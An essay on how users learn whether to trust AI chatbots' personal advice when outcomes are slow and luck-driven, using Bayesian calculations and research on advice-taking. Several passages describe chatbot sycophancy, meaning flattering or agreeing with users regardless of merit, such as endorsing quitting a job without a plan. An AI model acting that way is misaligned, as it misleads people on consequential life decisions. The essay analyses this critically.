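# How people learn whether to trust an AI advisor when outcomes are slow and partly luck

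## Trust, reliance and the claim that experience corrects them

Trust is a person's opinion of how good an advisor is, and reliance is how far they follow its recommendations. Psychologists have long studied both with human advisors. Researchers in human–computer interaction now study them with AI systems, especially chatbots that run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. Users can be expected to get better at judging how much to trust and rely on an advisor if they find out when its advice was bad and then trust it less. It is less clear that they improve when the advice concerns a job, a marriage or an investment, because the results arrive late and depend a good deal on chance.

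In a hypothetical case, Ruth has a secure but dull job managing payroll for an insurance company. A former colleague offers her a post at a start-up with twelve employees, at lower pay but with a stake in the company. She leans towards taking it. She describes the offer to a chatbot, mentions how bored she is, and asks whether she should go. The chatbot replies that the move fits what she wants and that she sounds ready for it, and she resigns. Two years later, the start-up may have grown and Ruth may be running a department, or it may have closed and she may be looking for work. In either case, it is hard to say what she may conclude about the chatbot.

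### Who asks AI for advice

Questions like Ruth's are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked for personal guidance, meaning what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these requests and career for 26%, while relationships and personal finance were noticeably less common.

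*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classed 27% of adult internet users in the United States as people who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Of that group, 38% had used it for personal advice in the previous six months, or roughly one adult internet user in ten. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* adds that 39% of the group had used AI to think about their career or education, and 41% to think about major financial questions. In Britain, 21% of 2,000 adults polled by Opinium said they use chatbots for personal guidance, and 54% of those users found the chatbot more helpful than family and friends. The Social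 Market Foundation, a think tank, published these figures in October 2026, and Christian Daily International reported them in *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*.

Message counts give lower figures than surveys. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reported that only 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 usage study concerned relationships or personal reflection, a narrower category than personal advice. The two kinds of figure are compatible, because someone who asks about a job offer once in six months and for help with emails every day counts fully in a survey but hardly at all in a tally of messages. Even a small share amounts to many messages, since ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026).

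### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's belief about how good and how well-meaning an advisor is. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, whatever she says she believes. Trustworthiness is how good and how well-meaning the advisor actually is. For an AI system, "well-meaning" can mean only that its makers built and trained it to serve the user's interests rather than, say, to keep her talking. A questionnaire could measure Ruth's trust, but the evidence of her reliance, if she relied on the advice at all, is her letter of resignation.

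*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical studies, makes much the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to a readiness to act than to a belief. The advantage of treating trust as a belief is that beliefs can be mistaken, so it makes sense to ask whether a user's trust fits her advisor.

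How much people trust a source often doesn't match how much they rely on it. The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help But Few Trust It* (2026) reported on a poll of 5,075 people, which found that about eight in ten American adults have at least some confidence in financial advisers. Yet of those who had sought financial advice, only about a third had gone to a professional adviser, while 73% had relied on their own internet research. Only 3% of adults trusted AI "a great deal" on managing money. Cost and access explain some of this gap. Anthropic found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, and someone in that position may rely heavily on a source they distrust. People can also rely on AI quickly and without much thought. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*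 (2026) reported that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it.

Conversely, Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may highly trust a system that aligns with her without ever assessing its advice.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibrated reliance

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can follow it or not. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) sorts the four resulting cases in what is now the usual way.

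| | The user follows the advice | The user does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct reliance on the advisor | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct reliance on oneself |

Too much trust should push people towards over-reliance and too little towards under-reliance; *Adjust for Trust* (2025) frames both as hypotheses to test.

The table assumes that somebody can say whether the advice was right. This is usually possible for a medical diagnosis but harder for Ruth, because personal advice may have no single correct answer, as Park and colleagues observe. A workable standard is that advice is right if it pointed to the option with the better prospects, judged by the user's values and by what she and the advisor could have known at the time. By this standard, the outcome can be good or bad whether or not the advice was right.

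A single case also doesn't settle whether a user relies on an advisor sensibly. Suppose that a chatbot is right on seven career questions out of ten, that Ruth alone would be right on six, and that she cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. If each question has only two possible answers, she does best by following the chatbot every time, which puts her in the over-reliance cell on three questions out of ten. Calibrated reliance means relying on advice as much as its quality on that kind of question warrants, so Ruth's policy is calibrated despite the three errors. Raees and Papangelis favour a stricter notion, which requires the user to tell correct advice from incorrect case by case, and they would class her policy as mere compliance. The stricter notion suits a radiologist who can look at the scan again. Ruth has much less to check an answer against, but experience might realistically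 teach her how good this advisor is in general.

A chatbot may be excellent on notice periods and poor at judging whether a start-up will last, so good results on one kind of question are weak evidence about the other. Users do seem to distinguish between kinds of question to some extent. In Enock and Margetts's British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK*, 67% of respondents trusted these systems for information about health, but only 38% for advice on personal relationships.

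Researchers usually measure reliance by asking people for a decision, showing them the advice, and seeing whether they change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this method cannot measure reliance when the first decision and the advice already agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advisor or kept to their own judgement. Ruth was leaning towards the start-up before she consulted the chatbot. She may have resigned because of its encouragement, or she may have been going to resign anyway, and she may not know which.

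Such agreement may result from sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. One of Anthropic's examples is telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

### Two kinds of feedback

People get correctness feedback when they learn whether the advice was right, as when a student checks the answers at the back of the book or a researcher reveals the solution to participants in an experiment. They get outcome feedback when they see how things turned out, which depends on the advice, on luck and on what they did.

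Ruth receives only outcome feedback. If the start-up closes, it may be because its largest customer went bankrupt, which is bad luck, or because she did her job badly. Or the business may never have made sense, in which case a competent advisor would have asked about its revenue before encouraging her. She sees the same result in all three cases, and good results are just as ambiguous.

She also can't compare her result with the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had she chosen otherwise, because nobody observes it. Perhaps the insurance company automated its payroll a year after she left and dismissed the whole department, so joining the failed start-up left her no worse off. Former colleagues can give her a hint about that, though she might have fared differently from them.

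The companies that run the chatbots also see little of what happens after a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or how people acted afterwards, and proposes interviewing users later to find out.

### The argument that experience corrects misplaced trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways people might respond to using the same AI system repeatedly. They might adapt to its accuracy, relying on it where it performs well and growing sceptical where it errs. Or they might come to rely on it regardless of its accuracy, because it is agreeable, sounds confident and imitates emotional connection. Conlon and Schwardmann outline a version of the first possibility for sycophancy, in which users who expect flattery can discount it and still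 use the information in the answer, much as an employer who reads many reference letters learns to discount the word "outstanding".

The claim that experience corrects trust describes fairly well how people could learn whether to trust a weather forecaster. They can check each forecast the next day, they can check about a hundred in a season, and carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains.

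To correct trust, experience must lower trust in a poor advisor and also preserve trust in a good one after an unlucky result. A user who abandons every advisor at the first disappointment will get rid of the poor ones, but she will also lose the good ones and will not have learned to tell them apart.

For experience to correct misplaced trust in this sense, five things must be true.

1. The outcome becomes known. This fails if the user never learns how the choice turned out, or learns it so late that she no longer connects it with the advice.
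2. The outcome reflects the advice, and not mainly luck or execution. This fails if good and bad advice lead to much the same spread of results, because chance and the user's own efforts decide most of them.
3. Enough outcomes arrive. This fails if the user faces decisions of the kind so seldom that no pattern can form before she has to decide again.
4. People read the outcomes properly. This fails if they credit the advisor with their good luck, blame it for their bad luck, or explain away results that ought to count against it.
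5. The revised opinion changes what they do next. This fails if a user who has come to think less of the advisor goes on following it, out of habit or for want of anyone else to ask.

The premises partly depend on one another. A loose connection between advice and outcome matters less when there are many outcomes. Ruth's old employer, for example, learns little about a driver from one accident but a great deal about its tariffs from ten thousand policies. More outcomes do not make up for misreading them, however. If a user interprets every result in the advisor's favour, each new one leaves her more mistaken. And even a perfectly accurate opinion of the advisor does not help a user who keeps acting as she did before.

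A researcher who reveals the right answer after each of many questions guarantees that participants get plenty of feedback and that it concerns only the advice. Such an experiment tests only whether people interpret the feedback correctly and act on it.

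## How much a single outcome can reveal about an advisor

Suppose Ruth reads her results perfectly and acts on what she learns. Whether the results contain enough information to correct her trust is then partly a matter of arithmetic, using Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. For simplicity, suppose she also assumes that her chatbot is either a good advisor, which is right on 90% of career questions, or a poor one, which is right on 60%. At first she thinks these are equally likely, so the odds that the chatbot is good are 1 to 1.

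Each thing she observes changes the odds according to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the chatbot is good than if it is poor:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 counts in the chatbot's favour, and one below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is close to 1, she was about as likely to see this outcome either way, so she has learnt almost nothing from it.

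### Learning from right and wrong answers

Suppose first that Ruth learns after every question whether the chatbot's answer was right. A right answer multiplies the odds that the chatbot is good by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. One right answer therefore raises the probability that it is good from 50% to 60%, while one wrong answer lowers it from 50% to 20%. Errors shift the odds more because a poor advisor makes four times as many errors as a good one, while both are right most of the time.

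Suppose she wants odds of 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. Multiplying a long string of ratios is awkward, so statisticians add their logarithms instead. If the chatbot really is good, nine answers in ten add ln 1.5, or 0.405, and one in ten adds ln 0.25, or −1.386. The average gain per case is therefore

0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.226

Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a total of ln 19, or 2.944. Dividing 2.944 by 0.226 gives 13, so Ruth needs about 13 cases on average. If the chatbot is poor, she needs only nine or ten to reach odds of 19 to 1 against it. A student who can check each answer at the back of the book could work through either number of problems in an evening.

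### Learning from results

Now suppose that Ruth sees only how things turned out. Say that right advice turns out well 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time, with luck accounting for the rest. These figures are only illustrative, but they describe a world in which good advice helps a fair amount and guarantees nothing. The two advisors' success rates are then

good advisor: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

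poor advisor: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

A 30-percentage-point gap in the quality of the advice has shrunk to 6 points in the results. A good result now multiplies the odds by 0.58 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.12, and a bad one multiplies them by 0.42 ÷ 0.48 = 0.875. The average gain per case in the natural log of the odds falls to about 0.00725, so Ruth needs about 406 outcomes to reach odds of 19 to 1, which would take about 400 years at one major career decision a year.

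Ruth should lower her probability that the chatbot is a good advisor from 50% to 47% if the start-up closes, and raise it to 53% if the start-up thrives. A single answer that she knew to be wrong would lower it more than ten bad results in a row would. After three major decisions, her probability would still be between 40% (if all three had gone badly) and 58% (if all three had gone well).

The figure of 406 is also only an average. After 406 outcomes, about one in nine users with a good advisor would still have evidence that, on balance, suggested the advisor was poor.

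How many outcomes she needs depends heavily on the amount of luck:

| Right advice turns out well | Wrong advice turns out well | Success rate, good advisor | Success rate, poor advisor | A bad result multiplies the odds by | Outcomes needed for 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 60% | 0.25 | 13 |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 58% | 0.43 | 22 |
| 80% | 20% | 74% | 56% | 0.59 | 42 |
| 70% | 30% | 66% | 54% | 0.74 | 99 |
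| 60% | 40% | 58% | 52% | 0.875 | 406 |

Halving the gap between the two success rates roughly quadruples the number of outcomes she needs. Even when luck plays a fairly small part, as in the 80% row, she would have to make 42 comparable decisions, more than most people face in a working life.

Accepting less certainty doesn't help much either. With as much luck as in the bottom row, she would still need about 150 outcomes to reach odds of only 3 to 1. If the poor advisor were much worse, and right on only 30% of questions, she would need about 100 outcomes to reach 19 to 1, but that advisor would be less accurate than a coin toss.

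### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, the advisor's quality is fixed and the success rates are known. Each assumption makes Ruth's task look easier than it is.

Her outcomes are unlikely to be independent. If the start-up fails, her savings and perhaps her marriage may suffer too, and a recession can make several good decisions turn out badly at once. Ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.3 between any two provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. The chatbot's errors may also have a common source. If it habitually underrates the risk of joining small companies, five questions about small companies test the same weakness five times and reveal little about its other advice.

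Its quality may also change over time, in which case results from an earlier period describe an advisor that may no longer exist.

If Ruth doesn't know how often right and wrong advice turn out well, she can't tell whether the advisor is good, even from thousands of outcomes. Suppose 58% of them are good. A good advisor would produce that result in the world described above, but so would a poor advisor who is right 60% of the time, if right advice turns out well 70% of the time and wrong advice 40% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58). More outcomes wouldn't help her distinguish the two, so she would need to know from some other source how much good advice helps.

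Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that when people don't know how often an AI system recommends each answer in each situation, there is no single correct Bayesian response to compare theirs with. In their experiment, 377 Americans judged from photographs whether people were over 21, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then revise their estimates. About half also received the system's accuracy and its rates of recommending each answer. Both groups moved most when the recommendation contradicted a firm opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Under Bayes' rule, undecided participants should have moved most. So even people who know the rates may not use them as Bayes' rule requires, though this experiment concerned their beliefs about the photographs, not about the advisor.

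### Kind and wicked learning environments

If the rates are known and the advisor is stable, enough cases will eventually overcome luck, but other obstacles remain however many cases there are. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) offers a way to distinguish luck from these obstacles by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they later use what they have learnt. The two settings match in a kind environment, apart from random error, but differ systematically in a wicked one because feedback is missing or misleading.

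Their example of a wicked environment is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could. He believed the disease showed in the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues with his fingers before making his prediction. He was always right, because he was carrying the infection from one patient to the next on his hands. Seeing more patients could only have made him more confident in the method.

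By this definition, luck alone does not make an environment wicked. Ruth's 406 outcomes belong to a kind environment where learning is too slow to be useful. Hogarth and colleagues accept that prediction can be harder in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. The distinction still matters because waiting longer or collecting a larger sample can fix noise but not systematic faults, several of which also affect personal advice.

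#### The life she didn't lead

Suppose Ruth could see how the option she didn't choose would have turned out, alongside the result of the one she did. Suppose also that the better option turns out well 60% of the time and the worse one 40%, independently of each other. Luck would still affect both outcomes, but she would need about 207 such comparisons to reach odds of 19 to 1, instead of 406 single outcomes.

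Seeing how the option she turned down would have gone would help a user more if she didn't know the general success rate. In a boom, most job moves turn out well whoever recommended them, so a user who sees only the result of her own move may credit the advisor for the effect of the economy. If she could also see how she would have done by staying, both outcomes would reflect the boom and she could allow for it.

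#### Advice she didn't follow

If Ruth had turned the start-up down, she would have learnt how another two years in payroll went, but nothing directly about the job the chatbot recommended. Two happy years in payroll would count slightly against the recommendation, but few people would treat uneventful years as evidence.

The advice Ruth follows is not a fair sample of the advice she gets. Suppose she is right on 60% of career questions, each question has two possible answers, her errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, and she follows its advice only when she already agrees. She then avoids many of the chatbot's mistakes. The advice she follows is right 93% of the time if the chatbot is good and 69% of the time if it is poor, and the success rates become about 59% and 54%. She would need about 640 outcomes of advice she had followed to tell a good chatbot from a poor one, and a poor chatbot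 would look better than it is.

The personnel manager in Hogarth and colleagues' main example has the same problem. He hires applicants who score well on a test and never finds out how the rejected ones would have performed. Even if he realises that this information is missing, it isn't clear how he should correct for it.

People avoid whatever once went badly for them, so they never collect the evidence that might have changed their minds. Denrell and March named this the "hot stove" effect. Suppose that users drop a chatbot after one bad result. At the rates used here, 42% of those with a good advisor would drop it after their first decision, compared with 48% of those with a poor one. The rule hardly distinguishes good advisors from poor ones, and users who wrongly dropped a good one would get no more results from it that could show them their mistake.

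#### Her own effort

Outcomes also depend on what the user does with the advice. If Ruth works every evening to keep a badly chosen start-up alive, she may turn a mistake into a success. Suppose such efforts raise the success rate of wrong advice from 40% to 50%, while right advice stays at 60%. Ruth is better off, but she can now learn even less from each result, and she would need about 1,600 of them. The chatbot's encouragement may also make her try harder. It can then help cause the success that seems to prove the chatbot right, much as the physician's examinations caused the typhoid.

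### Delay and the replacement of models

Results that take years are also hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Computer scientists use the term "credit assignment problem" for the task of working out which of many earlier decisions produced a result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, observed people struggling with it in games that lasted at most seven minutes. Participants commanded aircraft in a naval battle, with one AI system advising on defence and another on attack, and made a decision every minute. After poor results, they often failed to identify which decisions were responsible, and tended to blame one of the two advisors. The study analysed only 26 people, so it is better evidence that the difficulty exists than of how common it is. Ruth has to look back over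 two years, in which far more has happened than in a seven-minute game.

By the time someone learns how a decision turned out, the advisor she is judging may no longer be available. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after making it the default model. Someone who asked it about a job on its first day, and needed two years to see how the job went, would learn the result about eighteen months after the model was withdrawn.

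A user might not notice that the model advising her has changed. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued with a newer model, so a user could return to an old conversation, report how things had gone, and get a reply from a system that had never advised her. OpenAI can also update a model without renaming it. In February 2026 it updated GPT-5.2 Instant to give clearer and more relevant answers to people seeking advice, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable.

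Users also cannot count on keeping a model that has served them well. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back after some subscribers asked for more time with it, but was now retiring it, with only 0.1% of users still choosing it each day.

Ruth can still learn something about the new model from an old result if the two models are similar. Suppose the new model has a 50% chance of being exactly as good as the old one, and is otherwise equally likely to be good or poor. Even if Ruth were 95% confident that the old model was good, she should be only 72.5% confident in the new one. If she has seen only a single outcome from the old model, she can infer almost nothing about the new one. She may also form a view of the company that makes the models, but that is a separate question, and she has no additional evidence about it.

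### Levitt's coin tosses

Randomisation can supply evidence that individual experience lacks. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) showed this for major life decisions, using a coin as the advisor. A website launched in January 2013 invited people who couldn't make up their minds to let a simulated coin toss decide. Heads usually meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. Over about a year the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later, and also surveyed friends or relatives whom some of them had named.

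Six months after the toss, people who had made an important change rated their happiness about one point higher, on a ten-point scale, than people who hadn't. This comparison cannot show that the change made them happier. The people who made a change were also younger, poorer, less educated and less likely to be married, and they probably differed in other ways that nobody recorded.

The coin avoids the problem because chance alone decided who got heads. The tails group shows how the heads group would have fared, on average, without that result, which is the closest anyone can get to observing the counterfactual. On important questions, heads made people 11 percentage points more likely to report a change, and six months later the heads group was about a quarter of a point happier. Only about one person in nine had acted differently because of the coin, so Levitt in effect divided the difference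 in happiness by 0.11. He estimated that an important change raised happiness by about 2.2 points for the people the coin had swayed.

No participant could have found this out alone. Someone who got heads, quit and felt better could not know whether she would have felt better anyway. Her early impressions would not have helped much either. At two months, participants said whether they thought they had made the correct decision, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with their happiness at six months. That figure includes decisions about tattoos and facial hair, which probably matter little to anyone's happiness, and the link was somewhat stronger for important decisions. The estimated benefit of an important change also took time to appear. At two months it was about half a point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

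The coin's advice did not depend on anything about the people who received it. Even so, many of those who followed it into a new job or out of a relationship must have had good outcomes, and each of them could have taken this as evidence that the coin was a good advisor. But the benefit came from making a change, which suited people who were hesitating. A chatbot that encourages every hesitant user to go ahead could likewise build a good record with such people without judging any of their cases well.

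Estimates for any one kind of decision are much less certain. For quitting a job, Levitt estimated a gain of 5.2 points at six months, with a standard error of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.7 on a ten-point scale. Although over two thousand people had tossed a coin about their jobs, the data show little more than the direction of the effect.

Levitt's experiment has other limits. Participants were mostly young, male, highly educated and keen on his popular work, and the experiment deliberately recruited people who were torn about a decision. Many did not return the later survey, and those who had followed the coin were more likely to reply. Levitt checked for distortion using reports from participants' friends. He concluded that the coin's influence on decisions was probably overstated, but found no sign of a strong bias in the estimated effect on happiness. That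 estimate also assumes that the toss affected happiness only by changing what people did.

In Oxford University Press's announcement, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt drew a rule of thumb from these results that people who can't decide should choose the change. The rule may be good for people like his participants, but none of them could confirm or refute it from how their own life turned out. A company could in principle assess a chatbot's advice in a similar way by pooling its users' outcomes, though Levitt's confidence interval gives some idea of how many users it would need.

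### When one case is enough

People may not need hundreds of outcomes to judge advice that fails very badly or very quickly. Suppose the chatbot assures Ruth that she can leave the insurance company without notice, and a week later the company withholds a month's pay and shows her the notice clause in her contract. She surely learns a good deal from that.

She does, mainly because she has now received correctness feedback. The clause shows that the advice was wrong, whatever happens to the start-up. The speed of the result also helps, because a week left little time for luck or her own efforts to affect it. But in the original example, knowing that the advice was wrong only divides the odds that the chatbot is good by four, to a 20% chance, because even a good advisor is wrong one time in ten. A result that reveals only whether the advice was right or wrong can't lower the odds by more than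 that.

To reach odds of 19 to 1 against the chatbot from a single case, Ruth would need to see a mistake that poor advisors make at least 19 times as often as good ones. For example, the chatbot might have overlooked the clause even though she had pasted the whole contract into the conversation. If a good advisor does this once in 500 such questions and a poor one once in 20, the likelihood ratio is 0.04, and the odds are 25 to 1 that the chatbot is poor. A single success can be equally informative if a poor advisor would hardly ever achieve it, such as naming a rare disease that several doctors had missed and that a blood test then confirms.

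The severity of a failure does not determine how strong the evidence against the advisor is. Suppose that a new employer goes bankrupt within a year in 10% of cases after right advice and in 15% after wrong advice. Bankruptcy then follows a good advisor's recommendations 10.5% of the time and a poor advisor's 12% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.875, the same as for an ordinary disappointment in the earlier calculation. Losing her job and her savings would be far worse for Ruth than being bored in a new office, but it would be no stronger evidence against the chatbot.

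It might still make sense for her to stop using the advisor. If a second opinion is easy to get and another mistake would do serious harm, she doesn't need to be 95% sure that the advisor is poor before she stops. She would have the same reason to be cautious about any advisor she cannot check, including the next one she uses.

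## Advice discounting and the trust people start with

Because each outcome carries so little information, a user's opinion of an advisor tends to stay close to where it began. Suppose Ruth starts out 80% sure that her chatbot is a good advisor, while a sceptical friend gives it only a 20% chance. If luck matters as much as in the main example, three bad results in a row would lower Ruth's figure only to 73%, and three good ones would raise her friend's only to 26%, so Ruth would still trust the chatbot far more than her friend would.

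It therefore matters how much people follow an advisor they know little about. Psychologists have found that people usually follow such an advisor less than they should, which might seem to protect them from bad advice.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the evidence comes from the standard test of reliance, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant, or judge, typically estimates a number before and after seeing advice. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The man weighed 164 pounds, and accurate final guesses earned a chance at a $10 bonus.

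Researchers measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 149 has moved 6 of the possible 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3, or 30%. A weight of 0% means ignoring the advice, and 100% means adopting it. If the first guess was already 163, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

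The method also works for questions with two possible answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked participants which of two boxes contained more dots. Participants marked their answer on a scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right", heard an advisor's opinion, and marked the scale again. Ruth could mark her choice on a similar scale, from certain she should stay to certain she should go.

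### How much weight people give to advice

*Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews the early experiments, in which people revised their estimates after receiving advice but stuck too closely to their first ones. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and for years they estimated that people typically give advice a weight of about 30%.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 39%, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the advisor's. They also found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower. The participants' age, sex and country made no detectable difference, but the description of the advisor did. The weight was 32% when the description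 suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. This range is narrow, with only 16 percentage points between advisors people had reason to think were poor and those they had reason to think were good.

An average can also hide how individuals respond to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a newer meta-analysis of over 100,000 observations from 49 studies, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues distinguished between declining the advice, adopting it outright, and settling on something in between. Compromise was the most common response overall and outright adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

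### When discounting costs accuracy

Averaging two independent estimates helps because their errors partly cancel out. If the man in the photograph weighs 164 pounds and two people guess 150 and 172, they are wrong by 14 and 8 pounds, but their average is wrong by only 3. Cancellation is less complete when both guesses are too high or too low, but the average still does better in the long run than either of two equally accurate people. If neither tends to err in a particular direction, the expected squared error is

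(1 − w)² × (user's typical error)² + w² × (advisor's typical error)²

where w is the weight of advice. The table sets the user's typical error without advice at 100 and compares the best possible weight with the usual 39% and with complete adoption.

| Advisor's typical error | Best weight of advice | Error at the best weight | Error at 39% | Error at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 45 | 64 | 50 |
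| 100 | 50% | 71 | 72 | 100 |
| 200 | 20% | 89 | 99 | 200 |
| 300 | 10% | 95 | 132 | 300 |

When an advisor is as accurate as the user, moving 39% of the way toward its advice instead of 50% adds almost no error. Discounting adds a lot of error when the advisor is much more accurate than the user. It also adds more when people differ in how far they move. If half of them ignore an equally accurate advisor and the other half move 78% of the way, the average move is still 39%, but the typical error falls by only 9%, compared with 28% if everyone moves 39%.

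Participants might discount advice because they have good reason to think they know more than the advisor. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) introduces a task that can rule this out. The participant and the advisor estimate a value from separate sets of imperfect measurements, and if both get the same number of measurements, the best weight for the advice is 50% by construction. German and Chinese participants both gave advice too little weight, although the Chinese participants gave it more, mainly because they were more willing to average the two estimates.

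### Why people favour their own opinion

One explanation for advice discounting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's, as Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) proposed in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. Another is anchoring, in which people start from the first number they thought of and adjust it too little. A third is that people overrate their own judgement.

*Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this research, notes that people combine estimates accurately when none of the estimates is their own. Discounting is therefore not a general inability to combine estimates.

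Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested the explanations for advice discounting by secretly swapping the two opinions, so that participants mistook the advisor's estimate for their own and their own for the advice. Participants then favoured the advisor's estimate, even though anchoring and knowing their original reasons should both have drawn them towards their original estimate.

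They could still have invented reasons for the estimate they believed was theirs. But that should be harder in a hurry, and Trouche and colleagues found that time pressure did not reduce discounting. Reasons have some influence, but they don't seem to be the main cause. In another experiment described in *Context of advice*, people gave advice more weight after thinking of reasons it might be correct, and less after thinking of reasons it might be wrong.

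An inflated view of oneself fits the swap better, because people would favour whatever they took to be their own. It also fits Agarwal and Moehring's (2025) finding that people underused an AI system's predictions more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they distrusted the AI. Trouche and colleagues still concluded that none of the established explanations accounted for their results, and suggested that people are generally wary of advice because an advisor's interests rarely match their own exactly.

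### Whether people discount advice from AI

Logg and colleagues gave all participants the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged people's estimates.

| Task | Weight when described as an algorithm's | Weight when described as people's |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 45% | 30% |
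| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 38% | 26% |

They called this preference algorithm appreciation. When 119 other researchers tried to predict the results for romantic attraction, they expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice. Participants still discounted the algorithm's advice, giving it less than half the weight, but they discounted human advice more. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who were less accurate as a result. Participants also hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, which can turn people against it.

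Later experiments have had mixed results on whether people prefer algorithms. In *Better Decisions with Good Advice from Humans or Algorithms?* (Al Hussari, Brück and colleagues), participants doing a business task discounted an algorithm's advice more than a person's. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), people forecasting share prices relied on an algorithm as heavily as on financial experts and offered to pay the most for its advice, although its forecasts were no better.

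In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants forecast figures for a city government, such as the number of grant applications. The average weight of advice was 38% for a system described as the city's own AI, 41% for a personal AI assistant and 44% for a human expert. The city's AI had the highest weight under a second method of calculation, so the ranking means little. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand, so participants were responding to descriptions of AI rather than to a working system.

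*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a pension experiment in which the advice came from language models. Four hundred South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investments, saw either a bold or a cautious recommendation, and could then revise their choices. On average, the gap between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the gap between the recommendations. About a fifth of participants changed nothing, and those who made changes typically moved about halfway toward the recommendation.

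Some of them overrated their own portfolios. In the experiment, 27% believed their first portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only about 3%. Choi and colleagues asked about this after the final choice, however, so some participants may have been justifying that choice.

If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, they should discount a chatbot's advice less, since chatbots usually give reasons. In the pension experiment, the share that carried over was 41% with a short explanation and 32% without one, but this difference could easily be due to chance. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise reports that the chatbot's advice influenced people whether or not it came with a justification.

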